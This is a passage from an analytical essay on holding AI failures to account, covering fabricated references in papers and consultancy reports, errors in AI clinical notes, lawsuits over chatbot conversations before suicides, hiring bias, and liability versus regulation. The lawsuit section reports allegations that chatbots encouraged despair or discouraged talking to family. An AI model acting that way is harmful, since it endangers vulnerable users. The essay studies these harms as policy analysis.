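An invented case is easier to expose in court than a false statement is in most other settings. The court cases suggest six conditions for exposing an AI failure and holding someone responsible for it.

1. **A record of the output survives.** Otherwise, a dispute like Moffatt's comes down to one person's word against a company's.
2. **Someone can judge a single output false by a standard that all sides accept.** A case either exists or it doesn't. If the standard is open to dispute, the person responsible can defend the output as a matter of opinion, as lawyers can when they misdescribe a real case.
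3. **Someone has a motive and the means to check.** Avianca had both. Without them, even an error that is easy to check goes unnoticed.
4. **Someone can trace the harm to the output and to its user.** Otherwise, nobody knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the victim may not know that an AI system was involved.
5. **An authority can assign the cost.** The person responsible can ignore a mere complaint, as Mata's lawyers ignored Avianca's.
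6. **All this happens soon enough to matter.** The victim must still be able to benefit from the correction, or the penalty must still be able to change what somebody does next.

Most errors can stay hidden if just one condition is rarely met. Even if each condition held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, only about 26% (0.8⁶) would meet all six.

The table applies the conditions to five other failures.

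| Failure | Record | Standard | Checker | Tracing | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references in scientific papers | Yes | Yes | Weak motive | To the authors | Journals, which rarely act | Often after publication |
| False sources in consultancy reports | Yes | Mostly | Depends on luck | To the firm | The client, if there is one | Months |
| False entries in AI-written clinical notes | Note survives, audio may not | Needs the audio or a witness | Patient, who may not look | Difficult | Courts and regulators | Possibly after treatment |
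| Self-harm after chatbot conversations | Usually | Disputed | Strong motive | Causation disputed | Courts | Too late for the victim |
| Slight bias in hiring or advice | Often scattered | Statistical only | Weak motive | Rarely to one decision | Courts and regulators | Years |

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers resemble court filings most closely. They stay online under their authors' names, and a reader can look up the works they cite. But unlike a court filing, a paper has no opposing party who gains by showing that a reference is false.

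*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and the rest were from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. The team searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Because some real works are missing from all three, the team used the rate of failed searches before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models.

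By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a preprint collection for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend through August continued. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that ordinary authors had accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them.

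Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a narrower audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits found that fabricated references are increasing, but their rates differ greatly. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it could verify, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues give a rate of about one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. Part of the gap comes from the dates, since the Lancet figure also covers 2023, when fabrication was rarer. Another part probably comes from the references Topaz's team left out. The papers in the Lancet audit contained 125.6 million references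 in total, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), and an invented work is more likely to be among the 28.5 million that the team could not verify. The method used by Zhao and colleagues could overestimate the rate, because it counts any increase in unmatched titles, whatever the reason.

Existing checks stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, the main preprint site for physics and computer science, get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

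Even when someone finds a fabrication, the author rarely faces consequences. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit by February 2026. Topaz's team later examined 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that 619 of them contained references the team classed as fabricated, and that journals had retracted two of those.

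Editors disagree about what the penalty should be. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who formerly edited two leading American medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that other authors check theirs. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references are central to its conclusions, as in one paper where 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references, which is all that 91% of the affected papers had. His rule is fairer to authors whose data are sound, but a correction harms them so little that it probably won't be much of a deterrent.

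Some institutions have become stricter. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain unchecked AI text with errors such as nonexistent references (The Insider, 2026). In South Korea, a researcher received a three-year ban on journal publications after readers found errors in 17 of the roughly 40 references in a government-funded study of China's space industry (Korea JoongAng Daily, *False citing*).

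Delay is especially harmful here because it can corrupt the sources that checkers rely on. Once several papers have cited a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may list it as a separate entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A hurried editor who searches for the title may then take the entry as proof that the work exists.

### Consultancy reports with false sources

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to a colleague. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) says that he knew the colleague and that the book did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.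 Rudge told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Newsday.

Deloitte issued a corrected version that October and disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI. It refunded the last instalment of its fee, which CFO Dive puts at more than A$97,000 out of about A$440,000. The department said the substance of the review had not changed.

The process took about three months, less time than Mata, and didn't need a court because the client still had a contract with the firm. But the discovery depended on luck, because the person who caught the false references happened to know one of the supposed authors. The department was paying for the report and had the strongest reason to check it, yet published it with those references included.

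Other consultancies have since been caught making similar errors, mostly by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and gains publicity from such discoveries. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source. UBS, the UK's National Health Service and two transport companies called the report's claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. They had a motive to object because the claims were about them, as did Mississippi's lawyers, who quickly spotted false statements about their own case.

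EY had withdrawn a report on loyalty programmes a month earlier. It cited a McKinsey study that does not exist, and GPTZero traced the reference to a finance blog that had invented it months before. A research tool that searches the web can therefore return a fabricated source even when it accurately copies the page it found. GPTZero also accused PwC's Middle East branch of advertising a product with four government customers, of which it could find no trace outside PwC's own report. Infobae reports that by August 2026 Deloitte was the only one of the four firms to have admitted using AI, so for the other three, the involvement of a language model remains an inference.

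KPMG, EY and PwC appear to have published these reports to promote their services, so no client could ask for a refund. Their reputations suffered somewhat, which may hurt firms that sell advice on using AI responsibly. Even a paying client may not get any money back. In November 2025, another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian province, turned out to contain fabricated research. Fortune (2025) found no public information about a refund at that point.

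### False entries in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use programs that record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's file. The doctor is supposed to read and sign the draft, as a lawyer signs a brief. The draft might include a symptom the patient never mentioned or a drug nobody prescribed.

An AI-generated clinical note survives, but its accuracy is hard to judge without a recording. Zhao and colleagues point out that no index comparable to a citation database exists for factual claims in clinical notes. The best standard is the audio of the consultation, which some companies delete. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool used OpenAI's Whisper model, erased the original recordings for data safety reasons. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy but also destroys the evidence of any transcription error.

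*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The recordings were short and many were of people with a language disorder, so the rate in a doctor's office could be quite different. The software has probably changed since then, too.

Patients know what they said and are often the best people to catch a false entry in their medical notes, but many never read them. The error may do no harm until another doctor relies on it years later. By then, the original doctor is unlikely to remember the conversation, and it is hard to tell whether the AI tool or the doctor made the mistake, since doctors also wrote false entries before they had AI tools.

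No court seems to have issued a medical counterpart to Mata so far, a ruling that traces a specific injury to a specific AI-written sentence and orders someone to pay. Vendors could make this easier to trace by saving the program's first draft alongside the signed note. An investigator could then see what the doctor changed, as Judge Castel could see Schwartz's prompts. Keeping the audio for a limited time would also help, though the hospital would have to protect it from theft and misuse.

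### Suits over self-harm after chatbot conversations

Families who sue over self-harm often have more complete evidence than Castel had, because the chat logs can cover months of conversation. They also have a strong motive to read the logs, but these suits are difficult for other reasons.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide cite his long conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and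 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Plaintiffs in such cases usually claim that the chatbot did harm over many exchanges, by encouraging despair or discouraging the person from talking to family. A reader of the chat log can't check this claim by looking something up, and experts may disagree about what a safe reply would have been.

Causation is harder still, because a log shows what the person and the program wrote but not what would have happened without the program. In a civil suit, the family must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. In disputes over toxic chemicals, some American courts have used a statistical guide to this question. If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, the chance that it caused the disease in an exposed patient is roughly

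(R − 1) ÷ R

This exceeds 50% only when R is greater than 2. If a chatbot raised the risk of suicide among vulnerable users by half, R would be 1.5, and the chance that it caused any one death would be about 33%. By this measure, it would have caused a third of the deaths among those users, yet no family could win on the statistics alone. Evidence from the chat log can raise or lower the figure for one person, so judges do not have to apply the formula mechanically. But nobody yet has a reliable value of R for any chatbot.

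A penalty also comes too late to help the person who died, but it may protect later users if the developer changes how its product responds to people in distress. Some developers have added parental controls and other safeguards since the first suits, though publicity and pressure from legislators could explain those changes equally well.

### Bias that appears only in aggregate

Some AI failures, such as bias in which scientists get cited, leave no false statement to find. Zhao and colleagues audited references and found that when an invented one named a real scientist, that scientist had on average published 68.8% more papers than the authors in comparable real references. Invented references also credited authors with male names 6.4 percentage points more often. The real references in the same papers leaned towards prominent scientists too. A researcher who accepts an AI's suggestion to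 cite a prominent scientist has cited a real and relevant paper, and neither the researcher nor the less famous scientist left out has any reason to complain.

Hiring raises the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a program recommends 10% of applicants from one group for interview and 9% of equally qualified applicants from another. Rejected applicants from the second group see only the rejection, and most of them would have been rejected without the bias. By the usual statistical formula, an investigator would need about 13,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second group's rate were 5%, about 430 from each would be enough.

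Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The program in the example would pass, because 9% is 90% of 10%. But if a million people from the second group applied, they would still get about 10,000 fewer interviews than they would at the first group's rate.

In the best-known suit, Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Workday's software screens job applications for many employers. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's claim of age discrimination. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, but it lets applicants pool data that no single person would have.

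A regulator can instead require the statistics in advance. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age, so it would not have detected the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. Researchers who have access to a program can also create the missing record by testing it from outside, submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or date of birth.

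### How long rulings take and how long models last

Even when an error meets the other five conditions, the ruling can come after the developer has moved on to a different model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model that reached the top of this index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares those seven weeks with the time from a false output to a court's or tribunal's decision.

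| Case | False output | Decision | Weeks | Multiple of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | 1 March 2023 | 22 June 2023 | 16 | 2.3 |
| Flycatcher | 20 June 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 33 | 4.7 |
| Moffatt | 11 November 2022 | 14 February 2024 | 66 | 9.4 |
| Fitch | 20 July 2025 | 22 October 2026 | 66 | 9.4 |

The date given for Mata and Flycatcher is the filing date, so the model produced the text slightly earlier. At the median pace, the leader in the index would have changed twice during Mata and nine times during each of Moffatt and Fitch.

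The comparison makes the law look slower than it is, because people may keep using a model for years after it loses first place, perhaps to a rival company's model. OpenAI released GPT-4 thirteen days after the brief in Mata, but people with free accounts kept using GPT-3.5 until 2024. A better measure would be how long a developer keeps a model in service, which varies a good deal.

Still, some rulings concern models that hardly anyone can use any more. The Raine suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after the parents sued. A verdict could not make GPT-4o safer for ChatGPT's users, and it would be weak evidence about GPT-4o's successors, which OpenAI trained differently. Withdrawing a model also makes attribution harder, because an expert can no longer send it the same messages and see how often it responds the same way. Courts could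 require developers to preserve a model once someone has sued over it, as they already require parties to keep relevant documents.

A late ruling can still affect whatever outlasts the model. Air Canada is as responsible for the next chatbot on its website as for the one that misinformed Moffatt. Lawyers who fulfill their duty to read a case before citing it will catch fabrications from any model, including future ones. Developers also reuse training data, grading methods and staff from one model to the next, so faults in these can reappear. The tendency to guess instead of abstaining has persisted through several generations of models, which suggests that a penalty for it would still be useful years later.

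Delay only slightly weakens a company's financial incentive to take precautions. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a $1 million payment that a company expects to make in 15 months is equivalent to paying about $888,000 today. A developer that plans to stay in business has almost as much financial reason to take precautions against a slow lawsuit as against a fast one. A start-up that may close or sell itself within a year has less reason to take precautions against a slow one.

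Delay especially limits what developers can learn from a case. A ruling on a two-year-old model describes faults that the developer may already have fixed, and it cannot cover new ones. To find those, developers need incident reports, user complaints and tests. The penalty gives them a reason to look at these sources.

### When liability works worse than regulation

Liability makes a person pay after causing harm, whereas safety regulation sets requirements beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between them. He was writing about accidents in general, long before language models.

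Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, because they can choose the cheapest precaution themselves. An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than a regulator does, but it may not know how a hospital or an employer will use the model.

The possibility that the injurer cannot pay favours regulation. A company with $1 billion has no more to lose from causing $100 billion of harm than from causing $1 billion. The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. Victims may not sue because each has lost little, because the harm appears years later, or because they cannot prove who caused it. Both problems reduce what the injurer expects to pay:

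expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a successful suit × the smaller of the harm and the injurer's assets

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of misleading 100,000 customers, costing them $50 each, or $5 million in total. The expected harm is $500,000. If only 1% of the victims would sue and win, the company expects to pay about $5,000, so on financial grounds it would spend no more than that on prevention.

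Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Software can reverse this advantage. Checking whether a scientific reference exists takes very little effort at submission, but investigating a fabrication after publication takes time from editors, universities and authors. Topaz calls fabricated references "one of the few integrity problems that can be checked automatically" before publication.

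In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to the right amount of precaution, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. He concluded that using both is generally better. A regulator could set a minimum standard that prohibits the worst conduct, and the threat of a lawsuit would give companies a reason to do more where they know of a risk that the rules don't cover.

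### Punitive damages for warning signs

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend liability to disasters that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he observes that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes, up to human extinction, after which compensation would be impossible. In Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Any realistic award would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system would kill one million people or ten million.

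Weil's proposed solution in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is for courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that is correlated with an uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay for the possible catastrophe in cases where payment is still possible. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

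A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose also that the developer has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The punitive award would have to be

expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a warning case = $100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

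A developer that could lower the risk or the size of the disaster would then have a financial reason to do so. But if the chance of a warning case were only 1%, the award would have to be $10 billion, and many companies could not pay that either. Weil's method works only if warning cases are common enough to spread the cost over awards that companies can afford.

Weil, writing for LawAI, concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a warning, and that courts could not sensibly hold a company liable for starting a race that makes its competitors less careful.

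Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. If the example above used the higher estimate, the lower one would reduce the award from $1 billion to $10 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the smaller accident caused $5 million of harm, a $1 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil would need judges to compare the award with the harm the system might have caused, rather than with the compensation.

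Developers might also train a model to avoid the particular accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a disaster, or settle quickly so that no court awards punitive damages. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would reduce the larger risk. By that standard, fabricated citations should attract little or no extra penalty, because a developer could eliminate most of them by connecting its model to a legal database, which would not make the model safer in other respects.

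### Dispersed, irreversible and very large damage

Regulation is well suited to harm that is spread across many victims who do not know about it. A multiplied award can make up for a low number of lawsuits, but only if somebody brings the first one. If one misled customer in 100 had sued Air Canada and won, an award of 100 times Moffatt's C$650.88, or C$65,088, would have made the airline bear the whole loss. A job applicant who lost an interview through a one-point difference in selection rates has no screenshot and may never suspect anything, so a mandatory audit is more likely than a lawsuit to find the problem, however large the damages. Weil's proposal adds little here because the harm is well within what an employer or software company could pay for.

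For irreversible damage, the timing of the intervention matters more than the size of the award. Money does not restore a life, and Retraction Watch quotes Topaz as saying that the contamination of the scientific record "does not go away when the AI gets better". The prospect of a lawsuit can still prevent such harm if the developer foresees it. If the developer does not, the first victim is unprotected, and a regulator may not foresee the harm either. Early safety tests and reports of near misses can help both developers and regulators. Weil's damages would also make a near miss costly enough for a company to take seriously, provided that it caused someone a loss they could sue over.

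Ordinary liability is weakest, and the two approaches differ most, when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil disputes the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators are ready. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is good when developers know more than regulators and smaller accidents reveal the danger. But if a system could cause a catastrophe without an earlier accident, courts would have no case in which to award the damages he proposes. To reduce that risk, a government has to set requirements before the developer releases the system, even though it knows less about the system than the developer does.
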